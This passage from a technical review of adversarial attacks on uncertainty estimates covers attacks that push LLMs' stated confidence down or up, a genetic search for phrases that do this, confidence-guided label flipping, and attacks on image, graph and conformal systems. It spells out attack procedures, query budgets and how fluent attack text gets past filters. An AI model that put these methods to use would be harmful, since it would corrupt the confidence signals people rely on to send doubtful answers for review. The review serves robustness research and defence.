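The TruthfulQA results suggest the same problem. With chain-of-thought prompts, four attacks changed 14.3%, 85.7%, 28.6% and 100% of Llama-3-8B's right answers. These are all multiples of one seventh, and the percentages for wrong answers fit a total of 193. So the model apparently got only 7 of 200 questions right, or 3.5%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. It got 126 right with the base method. Reasoning step by step cannot plausibly do that much harm, so the software probably misread most of the answers.

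Obadinma and Zhu report that attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers. One of the results behind that figure includes only seven originally correct answers, all of which typos changed. The rates of answer change for Llama-3-8B with chain-of-thought prompts are therefore unreliable. They are also a poor guide to changes in confidence. On MedMCQA, typos changed 98% of that model's correct answers but lowered its confidence on only 23% of prompts.

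### An added phrase

An attacker can also look for a phrase that lowers confidence on any question. Obadinma and Zhu used a genetic search, which improves a set of candidates by combining and mutating the best ones:

1. Make 20 phrases, each of 20 random words from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty.
2. Add each phrase to the system prompt and measure the average confidence on 12 training questions with each of the four methods.
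3. Keep the four phrases that give the lowest confidence. Replace the others with new ones, made by splicing two good phrases together or by changing a fifth of the words in one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for G generations. Then measure all 20 phrases on 200 questions with each method and choose the best.

The paper gives the approximate number of model calls as

Z·S + G·ξ·Z·α + α·Z·S

where Z is the number of methods (4), S the number of questions in the first and last measurements (200), ξ the number of questions per generation and method (12) and α the number of phrases (20). The first term measures confidence without any phrase and takes 800 calls. Each generation takes 960, and the final comparison takes 16,000. The group tried between 20 and 50 generations, so one search takes between 36,000 and 64,800 calls. The formula seems to count self-consistency as one call per question, although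 it needs three replies. Counting all three raises the range to between 54,000 and 97,200.

The attacker makes these calls only once and can reuse the phrase on any number of questions. A filter might catch the phrase because it is a string of unrelated words, so a second version of the attack evolves readable sentences, using GPT-4 to rephrase and merge them. It runs for 100 generations, which takes 112,800 calls by the same formula, plus the calls to GPT-4.

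| Model | Added text | Average fall in confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Random words | 0.3 | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimized words | 10.3 | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimized sentence | 3.4 | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Random words | 0.8 | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Optimized words | 1.6 | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Optimized sentence | 6.7 | 6.5% | 25.9% |

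This is better evidence than the attacks on single questions, because the search chose each phrase on training questions and the table reports results on new ones, where luck in the search would not carry over. The largest fall was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B with chain-of-thought prompts on one question set, but the optimized words had almost no effect on GPT-3.5. The optimized sentence on GPT-3.5 comes closest to a label-preserving attack, since answers changed only slightly more often than with random words.

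A plain request works much better than either search. When Obadinma and Zhu added a sentence to the question asking for a low confidence score, the base score fell by 61 points on Llama-3-8B and 62 on GPT-3.5. The same sentence in the system prompt lowered it by 50 and 29 points, respectively. An attacker who can add text needs a search, which takes tens of thousands of calls, only if something would block the plain request.

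Attacks can also raise confidence. The two attack searches only tried to lower it, because the models were already so confident that there was little room to go higher. But when a sentence declaring complete confidence was added to the question, GPT-3.5's multi-step confidence score rose by 28 points to 97.4%. Raising confidence is more dangerous than lowering it for a system that sends doubtful answers to a human.

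### Defences that disturb the confidence themselves

Obadinma and Zhu tested existing defences against the optimized sentence on Llama-3-8B. One defence, paraphrasing, rewrites the whole prompt to try to break the attack. On MedMCQA with the base method, paraphrasing prompts without the added sentence lowered average confidence by 0.5 points. With the sentence, average confidence was 34.5 points lower on the paraphrased prompts than on the originals, although the sentence alone had lowered it by less than one point. Paraphrasing may have turned an indirect hint into a clearer instruction, or made replies harder to read. On StrategyQA, paraphrasing prompts without the sentence raised confidence by 24.8 points.

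SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that bypass a model's safety training, randomly alters the prompt's characters. It changed the stated confidence on 71.5% to 100% of clean (unattacked) prompts and shifted average confidence by up to 14.4 points. These effects were often larger than those of the attack it was meant to stop.

A filter has the advantage that it does not alter the prompts it accepts. The group tried a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, and a screening tool called LLM-Guard. In most cases, both let through the majority of prompts on which the sentence had lowered the model's confidence. The perplexity filter's result is unsurprising, because the sentence was designed to read naturally.

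A newer detector tracks the model's uncertainty about each next word in a prompt and raises an alarm when unusual values accumulate. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) gives an example of it catching fluent attack text that a perplexity filter misses. The attack in that example doesn't target confidence, so the detector would still need testing on phrases that do.

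Changing how the model reports its confidence didn't help either. In one variant, the model states its confidence in a separate step and isn't told that it wrote the answer. The attacks still lowered Llama-3-8B's score by an average of 8.6 points and GPT-3.5's by 2.8. Another variant replaces percentages with seven phrases, from complete certainty to great uncertainty, and the attacks lowered both models' scores by about 6 points on average.

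### Confidence as a guide to changing the answer

Formento and colleagues instead use stated confidence to help them change a classifier's answer, since a drop in confidence means they are getting closer. Label-only attacks on text, which lack this information, typically change many words at once until the answer flips, then restore as much of the original as they can, checking with a query after each change.

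To get a usable score, the attacker asks the model for several guesses (6 or 20, depending on the task) and then for its confidence in each, on a five-level scale from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess adds one point to its class, plus one to five more for its confidence level. The attacker uses each class's share of all points as its probability. If four guesses of "true" add 20 points and two guesses of "false" add 5, the score for "true" is 80%, ignoring a small constant in the formula.

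The attack chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a synonym if the score of the current answer falls, and stops when the answer changes. In one example, replacing two words changed a film review's label from positive to negative. The score for "negative" rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after the first replacement and to 0.78 after the second.

The tests used 500 examples per task and two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were SST-2 (film reviews), AG-News (news topics) and StrategyQA. The table compares the attack with two label-only methods, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer.

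| Model and task | Success with confidence | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer | Total queries per success with confidence | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 19.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 111 | 114 | 296 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG-News | 30.7% | 26.7% | 19.4% | 139 | 163 | 125 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 45.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% | 19 | 27 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.1% | 130 | 94 | 242 |
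| Mistral-7B, AG-News | 38.3% | 20.0% | 26.4% | 112 | 174 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 39.3% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 22 | 28 | 64 |

Using stated confidence gave the highest success rate in all six cases, but it didn't reliably reduce the number of queries needed per success. Formento and colleagues stress that a successful attack on Llama-3-8B with film reviews took 25.6 queries, against 83 for SSPAttack. Those figures leave out the queries used on failed attempts, and most attempts fail. The last three columns, calculated for this report, include them by dividing the average number of queries over all attempts by the success rate. By this measure, the new attack needs the fewest queries in only three of the six cases.

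In Formento and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded most often on StrategyQA, where the stated confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Llama-3-8B and 0.64 for Mistral-7B. They succeeded least often on the film reviews, where the AUROC was above 0.95. This pattern doesn't match the researchers' expectation that such attacks will grow stronger as models become better calibrated. The tasks differ in other ways, though, and both models were right on only about 60% of StrategyQA questions, so many answers there may have been easy to flip. Still, the search requires only a score that falls when a change of wording brings the particular answer closer to flipping, even if that score is inaccurate on average over many questions.

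A later paper, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), also uses the confidence that a model expresses in text to guide attacks. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) warns that well-calibrated confidence can help attackers as well as users. It also finds that a common training method, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, pushes the model towards overconfidence. If this overconfidence also appears in the confidence that models state, models trained this way might give an attacker less information, because a score that stays near 100% doesn't show which changes help, though such a score would be equally useless to an honest user.

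### Uncertainty measured by repeated sampling

Instead of asking for a number, a user can ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy makes this precise. The user draws N answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes

SE = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. If eight say Paris and two say Lyon, it is 0.50 (with natural logarithms).

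An attacker can compute this by querying the model repeatedly, without the service's cooperation. However, the estimate takes many queries and is imprecise. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is too low on average, because a small sample misses some of the possible answers. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% is absent from 60% of samples of ten. An attacker who tries a hundred changes of wording with ten answers each would need a thousand calls. The scores would still be noisy, so the attacker would again risk choosing a wording that scored best by chance.

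Attackers can also manipulate sampling-based measures. The image border described earlier, which sends questions to a more expensive model, also cut the agreement between repeated answers by about half. For text, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty measures on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. They added an instruction to sound confident before each of 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 mathematics problems, to try to make the measures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

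For Llama-3-8B, they wrote the instruction by hand. For GPT-4o-mini, a language model proposed a new version in each of 15 rounds, based on how earlier versions had affected accuracy and three of the uncertainty measures on 150 questions. Testing every version on every question takes 2,250 tests (15 × 150, calculated here), each of which needs several sampled answers. The search was meant to keep accuracy unchanged, so it is closer to a label-preserving attack than Obadinma and Zhu's methods are.

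The instruction about tone made many of the measures less useful. On GPT-4o-mini, it did the most harm to measures that use the probabilities of the generated words, among which Bakman and colleagues include their version of semantic entropy. Measures that only compare the sampled answers were less affected, probably because the instruction changes how a model phrases its answer more than which answer it gives. Random typos had little effect on most of the measures, but they were not chosen by a search.

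Stated confidence was a poor basis for a threshold even without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues used some of the trivia questions to set thresholds meant to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on other trivia questions. For Llama-3-8B, that share differed from the target by an average of 17 percentage points with stated confidence and 3.5 with semantic entropy. When the thresholds were set on mathematics problems instead, the average differences grew to 28 and 7 points.

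Sampling cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines agreement between answers with word probabilities, reports that consistently confident errors remain hard to identify. An overconfidence attacker who gets the model to give the same wrong answer in every sample reduces the semantic entropy to zero.

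## Black-box and white-box attacks on the same models

On the same image classifiers, Obadinma and colleagues found that black-box attacks with score queries usually did more harm than white-box attacks with gradients. Galil and El-Yaniv's results for ACE instead fit the expectation that white-box attacks set the upper limit on harm, since a white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows. Because of that expectation, an owner who wants to know the worst that an attacker could do usually tests the model with full access.

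### ACE with the exact gradient

In the white-box version of ACE, the attacker computes the gradient on the target instead of on a substitute. The rest of the algorithm is the same, including halving the step whenever the label changes. The table gives the AURC on ImageNet, multiplied by 1,000. The last column, calculated here from each model's accuracy, shows what the AURC would be if every mistake ranked above every correct answer.

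| Target | Before | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 261.0 | 521.6 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 617 |

With an ε of 0.005, the white-box attack came close to the highest possible AURC on all five networks. On EfficientNetB0 it reached 553.3, against 185.1 for the black-box attack. Under the white-box attack, almost all of the 20% of answers in which EfficientNetB0 was most confident would be wrong. The gap is much smaller on ResNet50 (555.4 against 436.9), probably because the black-box attacker's substitute was made up of ten other ResNet50 networks.

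Full access also removes most of the protection that ensembles and dropout seemed to give. For an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, the AURC was only 279.1 under the black-box attack, even when the substitute had the same architecture, but 523.3 under the white-box attack. With ten networks, the white-box figure was still 510.5. Ensembles did help against the smallest perturbations. At an ε of 0.0005, the AURC was 269.0 for a single network and 133.7 for ten. For MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes, the AURC was 212.6 under the black-box attack and 622.9 under the white-box attack.

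Galil and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet, the network with a trained rejection output, only with full access. One version accepted 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images and got 0.12% of those wrong. An attack that followed the gradient of the softmax confidence, with an ε of 0.005, raised the error rate to 7.96% on the same number of accepted images. The network gets 5.17% of all images wrong, so the highest possible error rate on the accepted images was 7.98%, and the network accepted nearly every image it misclassified. Following the gradient of the rejection output, which decides what to accept, raised the error rate slightly less, to 7.47%.

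### The exchange rate in perturbation size

On EfficientNetB0, the black-box attack needed an ε of 0.05 to raise the AURC to 300.9. The white-box attack did about the same harm (291.5) with an ε of 0.0005, so the attacker without gradient access needed a perturbation 100 times as large. Rounding to 8 bits would erase the smaller perturbation, so an attacker who must submit ordinary image files can't use the full advantage of white-box access. The comparison at an ε of 0.005 is therefore more practical.

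The exchange rate between black-box and white-box perturbations is lower when the perturbations are small. On every network except ResNet50, a white-box ε of 0.00005 did slightly more harm than a black-box ε of 0.0005, so a black-box attack needs a little over ten times the ε to do the same harm. This report uses that factor to estimate how well the substitute predicts the target's gradient. For a small step, the change in confidence is proportional to the sum of the gradient's entries, each multiplied by the sign the attacker chose for it. If the signs are right for a share s of the gradient's total absolute size, the step has 2s − 1 times the effect of a white-box step of the same size. An effect of one tenth means that s is 55%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random signs.

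An attacker with score queries would need about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries per image, to get a direction as good as the mismatched substitute's, according to the formula for natural evolution strategies. The matching substitute gave a much better direction. On ResNet50, it had more than a third of the effect of the exact gradient, and a query attacker would need about 50,000 queries to equal it.

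The black-box attack needs a larger ε than the white-box attack to do the same harm. The ratio between the two grows at larger steps because the black-box attack gains less and less from increasing ε. On MobileNetV2 and VGG16, the white-box attack at ε = 0.0005 did more harm than the black-box attack at ε = 0.05, so the ratio exceeds 100. On DenseNet161, it was between 20 and 40.

The white-box attack can also do less harm with a larger step. With the variance of MobileNetV2's dropout passes as the uncertainty estimate, the AURC was 624.3 after an attack with an ε of 0.005 but only 444.9 with an ε of 0.05. Any perturbation allowed at 0.005 is also allowed at 0.05, so the best attack at 0.05 must do at least as much harm as the best attack at 0.005. ACE doesn't find that attack because it takes a single step in a straight line. A white-box result therefore measures the harm done by one search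 method, and the worst case may be worse.

### Where queries beat gradients

For their white-box tests, Obadinma and colleagues kept the objectives and the ε of 0.05 from their query attacks but replaced the random squares with projected gradient descent. The table compares the ECE after the two kinds of attack.

| Target | Underconfidence, queries | Underconfidence, gradients | Maximum, queries | Maximum, gradients |
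|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.540 | 0.213 | 0.606 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.361 | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.396 | 0.233 | 0.419 | 0.226 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.572 | 0.277 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.426 | 0.489 | 0.415 | 0.488 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.459 | 0.321 | 0.519 | 0.302 |

The black-box version of the maximum miscalibration attack did more harm than the white-box version in five of the six settings, and on the CIFAR-100 ResNet it produced more than three times the ECE. The exception was the ViT on Caltech-101, where the white-box attack reached an ECE of 0.488 and the black-box attack 0.415. That lead is uncertain because the white-box result varied a lot between the three training runs (a standard deviation of 0.070). Many black-box attacks on Caltech-101 also ran out of queries before they finished.

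The gradient attack must have been far from the best possible. In all six settings, its maximum-miscalibration version produced a slightly lower ECE than its underconfidence version. A search that came close to the maximum would produce an ECE at least as high as that of an attack that lowers every confidence, including on wrong answers.

### Why the gradient attack fell short

Projected gradient descent is normally very good at changing labels, which is a problem for an attack that has to preserve them. Obadinma and colleagues found that blocking every update that changed the label worked poorly because it blocked too many, so they applied only a random part of each update. The underconfidence attack used a dropout value of 0.95, which presumably discarded 95% of the changes at each step. Each of its ten steps could move a coordinate by 5/255, or about 0.02. If each step made a new random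 choice, about 60% of the coordinates never changed (0.95¹⁰). The group's own explanation is that the updates with the greatest effect on confidence were also the most likely to change the label, so mostly weak ones remained.

On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the average confidence after the underconfidence attack was 0.747 with gradients and 0.465 with queries. The fixed step size was probably a large part of why the gradient version lowered confidence less. To a first approximation, moving a random 5% of the coordinates by 0.02 has the same effect as moving all of them by 0.001. Even a step that small can be too large for an image near the decision boundary. In the white-box ACE tests on VGG16, a first step of 0.0005 changed the label of between 23% and 45% of the images (derived here from the average ε after halving). ACE then halves the step and tries again. The published settings of the calibration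 attack list no such halving, so an image less than one step from the boundary may have stayed where it was.

The differences between the datasets support this explanation. The gradient attack did best on the models whose labels are hardest to change. For the ResNet-50, the median number of queries in the underconfidence attack was 43 on CIFAR-100, 103 on GTSRB and 260 on Caltech-101, and the ECE after the gradient attack rose in the same order, at 0.213, 0.233 and 0.388. The ViT shows the same pattern. When the decision boundary is far away, the attack can take several steps before it risks changing the label.

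But the label constraint can't fully explain why queries outperformed gradients. Raising the confidence moves an image away from the boundary, and the overconfidence attack used a dropout value of only 0.2, yet queries produced a higher average confidence than gradients in all six settings. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, for example, the averages were 0.996 and 0.951. Steps of 0.02 may overshoot here too, as ACE's large steps did.

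Rounding errors are another possible cause. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that floating-point underflow and rounding distort the gradients of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and make models look more robust than they are. The paper covers attacks on the label, but similar errors could affect attacks on a very confident model's uncertainty estimates, which also work with probabilities close to 0 and 1.

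The query attack could also use more computation than the gradient attack. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so ten gradient steps take about as long as 30 queries, while the query attack could make up to 1,000. This difference matters less for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the underconfidence attack used an average of 74 queries.

### When a weak attack makes a model look safe

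A white-box attacker can also run the query attack, so full access allows an ECE of at least 0.606 on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. The gradient attack's ECE of 0.187 is evidence of a weak optimizer, and the owner can learn very little about the model from it.

An owner who relied on the gradient results alone could also choose the wrong model. Obadinma and colleagues ran the underconfidence attack on nine networks trained on CIFAR-100. Under the gradient attack, Swin-Tiny looked the safest of the nine, with an ECE of 0.142, while Swin-Base reached 0.217. The query attack reversed their order, raising Swin-Tiny to 0.500 and Swin-Base to 0.464. Both models are badly miscalibrated after the query attack, and Swin-Tiny's large apparent advantage was an artefact of the gradient search.

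The gradient attack's one advantage was that its perturbations transferred better from the ViT to a ResNet than those made with queries, although they did less harm to the ViT itself.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A test can measure how much access to gradients helps an attacker only if the black-box and white-box attackers have the same objective, ε, rule for preserving the label, amount of computation and stopping rule. They should also attack the same images and be scored with the same measure.

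The two versions of ACE differ only in the source of the gradient, so the difference between 185.1 and 553.3 is a fair estimate of what the exact gradient adds to the algorithm. However, the attacks ended up with different perturbations, and the white-box attack did three times the harm with little more than half the perturbation. On EfficientNetB0, both attacks started with an ε of 0.005, and halving reduced the average to 0.0045 for the black-box attack and 0.0026 for the white-box attack, whose steps reached the boundary sooner.

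The two calibration attacks share an objective and a nominal ε but differ in most other respects. The query attack has up to 1,000 tries to meet its stopping rule, while the gradient attack makes its updates sparse and has only ten steps. A better test would let the gradient attack shrink its steps and continue until it met the same stopping rule. Researchers could then plot the ECE against computation for both attacks.

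Equal computation is the right condition for comparing algorithms, but a worst-case estimate for an owner should give each attacker its own realistic budget. A black-box attacker is limited mainly by queries, which cost money and can trigger an alarm, while a white-box attacker pays only for computing time. The white-box figure for each image should be the worst result of any attack, including the query attacks.

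Suya and colleagues' critique of black-box evaluations leads to the same rule. In their example, a newer attack seemed better than an older one only because the comparison denied the older one a substitute model. A white-box test without query attacks makes the same mistake, since it also leaves out a method the attacker could use. The black-box results in both studies are open to this criticism too. ACE's attacker sees only labels, so its 185.1 doesn't show what an attacker could do to EfficientNetB0 with score queries. The query attack on calibration starts from the unaltered image and tries random squares, although an attacker with a similar model could start from a transferred perturbation and use queries to improve it. Both figures are therefore lower bounds on what a black-box attacker could achieve.

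### Stronger objectives

The other weakness of the calibration attacks is that their underconfidence objective aims only for a tie between the top two classes, which more computation wouldn't fix. In *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) introduce two underconfidence attacks. One creates ambiguity between a pair of classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads the uncertainty over all classes, which can push the confidence much lower. Across six architectures and seven datasets, including medical images, they report a stronger attack than the previous best in 14 of 15 dataset-architecture combinations.

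Underconfidence Adversarial Training uses the attacks as a defence by training the model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Of the methods compared on CIFAR-10, it gave the highest robustness against all the underconfidence attacks. Against attacks on the label, it did about as well as ordinary adversarial training or better, with half the gradient steps. This training requires the model's gradients, so the results belong on the white-box side of the comparison and don't establish how many score queries ConfSmooth would need.

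The attack on graph neural networks by Dang and colleagues is also a white-box attack. The attacker can change only links to the item under attack, as a fraudster can make transfers to and from their own bank account but not between other people's. Besides an objective that aims for equal probabilities across all classes, the attack has three features that deal with the problems of the gradient attack on images:

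1. It estimates from the gradient whether changing a link would also change the label, and gives such links a lower priority.
2. If the label does change, it doesn't stop or undo the change. It switches to a different objective that tries to restore the original label with further changes.
3. It keeps several promising versions of the graph at once, a method known as beam search, so one bad choice of link doesn't end the attack.

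In a test on 100 items, this attack succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 0.364. A simpler gradient attack with the old objective succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.285. Another gradient method ran for 15,921 seconds and failed on all 100. Random changes to the item's links took 2.1 seconds, succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds as much as the best attack. Here again, a method without gradients beat a poor gradient method.

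The search method matters as well as the objective. The group added the features one at a time to attacks on models recalibrated with temperature scaling. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the new objective alone raised the ECE after the attack from 0.048 to 0.073, and the complete attack raised it to 0.089. On PubMed, another citation network, the ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.135, and almost all of the increase came from beam search.

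These values and the much larger 0.606 for images probably measure different things. If labels stay the same and the average confidence of a well-calibrated model falls by 0.364, the usual ECE must end up above 0.3, but the highest value Dang and colleagues report for an underconfidence attack is 0.162. Their proofs use a class-wise ECE, which averages the errors in the probabilities of all classes, including the many that are close to zero. If the experiments use it too, the figures can't be used to compare graphs with images.

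The group also offers a theorem that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both directions of attack. For overconfidence, it gives the ECE after a perfect attack on a model with accuracy a and K classes as

[(K − 2)·a + 1] / K

The published formula can't be right, because with seven classes it gives an ECE of 0.86 to a model that is always correct and always 100% confident, which is perfectly calibrated. The error is in how the proof treats items that the model did not assign to a given class. It counts correct predictions of other classes when it should count items that truly belong to the given class. With that corrected, the class-wise ECE is 2(1 − a)/K (derived here), where a is accuracy and K is the number of classes, so it falls as accuracy rises. The measured values after overconfidence attacks were between 0.018 and 0.088, far below what the published formula predicts for any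 reasonably accurate model. Under underconfidence attacks, the usual ECE does rise with accuracy, because lowering confidence leaves a larger gap between confidence and accuracy when the model is right more often.

An attacker with score queries could imitate the graph attack by trying every possible link and keeping the best ones. Cora has 2,708 papers, so each paper has 2,707 possible links. If the attacker makes five changes and keeps the five best versions of the graph after each one, the search would take about 57,000 queries for one paper, while the white-box attacker needs 21 gradient computations (both figures derived here). In a bank's network, each query would also require the attacker to make or cancel a real transfer.

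## Tests on conformal prediction, Bayesian networks and out-of-distribution detectors

A system can also express uncertainty as a set of labels, as disagreement among several networks, or as a score for how unfamiliar an input looks. Researchers have attacked all three, mostly with full (white-box) access to the model. A successful white-box attack shows that a harmful input exists within the allowed perturbation size, but not that an attacker could find it with a practical number of queries.

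### Conformal prediction sets

An attacker can remove the true label from a prediction set, which breaks the coverage guarantee, or add wrong labels until the set is too large to use. Recall that the cut-off is the k-th smallest score among n labelled calibration examples, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The guarantee depends on a comparison of ranks, which an attack on the new input upsets:

1. The true label of a new example also has a score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to take any place in the combined order, from 1 to n + 1.
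2. The new score is within the cut-off if it takes one of the first k places. The probability of this is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α.
3. The attacker alters the new input to raise the true label's score. The calibration inputs stay as they were, so the new score tends to land near the end of the order, and step 1 no longer holds. The cut-off doesn't adjust, because the developer computed it from unaltered inputs.

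Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.31, 0.43, 0.58 and 0.72, each equal to 1 minus the probability of the true label. For 90% coverage, k is 9, so the cut-off is the ninth-smallest score, 0.72, and the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.28. The new input is a photograph of a wolf.

| Label | Before | After removing the true label | After enlarging the set |
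|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 (in) | 0.55 (in) | 0.41 (in) |
| Wolf (true) | 0.31 (in) | 0.26 (out) | 0.30 (in) |
| Fox | 0.19 (out) | 0.19 (out) | 0.29 (in) |

The predicted label stays "dog" in both attacks. The first attack raises the score of "wolf" from 0.69 to 0.74, which is past the cut-off, so "wolf" drops out of the set. The user now sees only "dog", which looks more certain but is wrong. In the second attack, the set grows to include every label, so it still contains the true one but no longer rules anything out.

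If an attacker could add 0.15 to every true label's score, the effect would be the same as lowering the cut-off to 0.57. Only seven of the nine calibration examples would then pass, instead of all nine. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives lower and upper limits on the coverage under attack, which is the share of true labels that remain in their sets. The lower limit counts true labels whose score stays within the cut-off at every point the attacker can reach, and the upper limit counts those whose score is within the cut-off at at least one of these points.

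Requiring the attacker to preserve the predicted label limits how far coverage can fall (derived here). With the score used above, the most probable label is always the last to leave the set. If the service never returns an empty set, the set therefore contains the true label whenever the prediction is right, and a label-preserving attack cannot push coverage below the model's accuracy. For a model with 90% coverage and 85% accuracy, coverage can fall by at most five percentage points. This limit does not constrain an attacker who may change labels or one who only wants larger sets.

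The most severe white-box result in this section is the growth of prediction sets. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested two common conformal methods with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and an ε of 8/255. Coverage stayed good, but the sets grew to include nearly every class. Coverage can survive a strong attack if the calibration images undergo the same attack, because their scores are then comparable to those of the new images. The cut-off rises as a result, which makes the sets larger. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how coverage changes when the attack on the calibration inputs differs in strength from the attack on new ones.

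An owner who monitors only coverage would miss an attack on set size. Even without an attack, set size can vary widely at similar coverage. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-100 all had coverage near 90%, but their average set size ranged from 8 to 74 of the 100 labels.

The 2024 study also used AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, including Square Attack. This comes close to a black-box test, but AutoAttack is designed to change the label, and it uses Square Attack only on images whose labels its gradient attacks failed to change. The results therefore don't show what queries alone could do to a prediction set. An attacker who knows the true label and sees class probabilities could use Square Attack's random search to lower that label's probability, which in the wolf example has to fall by only a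 little over 0.03. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also considers an attacker who alters the calibration set to reduce coverage, but this requires access to the developer's data.

### Dropout, ensembles and distance to a class

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure uncertainty partly by how much several predictions for one input disagree. An overconfidence attacker tries to make the predictions agree, whether or not they are right. Ledda and colleagues tested three white-box attacks of this kind on networks trained on CIFAR-10:

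- The Minimum Variance Attack directly lowers the variance of the predictions.
- The Auto-Target Attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class. The variance first rises as the prediction approaches the decision boundary and falls only after the label has changed.
- The Stabilizing Attack pushes the average towards whichever class is already the most likely.

Each attack took 150 gradient steps and used 30 sampled predictions per step, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255. The Stabilizing Attack was the most effective overall, and neither it nor the Minimum Variance Attack reduced accuracy. At 8/255, the variance fell from similar starting levels to about 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five networks and 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. ACE did less harm to an ensemble than to a single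 network, but that comparison did not include dropout.

The group also mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, which contains classes the networks had never seen. Without an attack, the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images, so a system could reject those first. As the perturbations of the unfamiliar images grew, the system began to reject familiar images first.

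Ledda and colleagues also attacked deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which runs the network once and measures how far the input's internal representation lies from the centre of the nearest class. Moving the input towards a class centre makes DUQ's prediction look certain, and even small perturbations quickly undermined its ability to reject unfamiliar images. Raising the allowed perturbation ε further did not reduce accuracy to zero, which they take as a possible sign that DUQ gives unfamiliar images higher uncertainty. The attack's step size may also explain this result. It took ten steps of 0.001, so starting from the original image it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, whatever the value of ε.

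Ledda and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work. The Stabilizing Attack looks the easiest to adapt, because its objective is the average probability of the top class, which a score query returns. The Minimum Variance Attack would need a service that also reports the variance. One useful gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes about 256 noise-free score queries by the earlier formula, so 150 steps would take about 38,000 (derived here). Dropout noise would raise that number, and a random search might lower it.

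### Segmentation maps

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image and can estimate its uncertainty about each label. Doctors could use these estimates to decide which parts of a tumour's outline to check. Ledda and colleagues attacked a segmentation network that used dropout, testing on the everyday photographs in PASCAL VOC with an ε of 2/255 and 100 gradient steps.

The Minimum Variance Attack lowered uncertainty overall but was less effective along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues think this is probably because the network has to switch abruptly from one label to another there. They therefore tried pushing every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background". In the two photographs they show, this lowered both variance and entropy at every pixel.

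This second attack changes the labels, because its purpose is to erase the object from the map. On a medical scan, the map would show no tumour and no uncertain region to prompt a second look. Two photographs can show that such inputs exist, but are too few to show how often the attack succeeds. An attacker who relies on queries could need many of them to find such inputs, since one useful gradient for a 500-by-375-pixel photograph would take about 47,000 score queries (derived here).

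### Bayesian networks and label attacks

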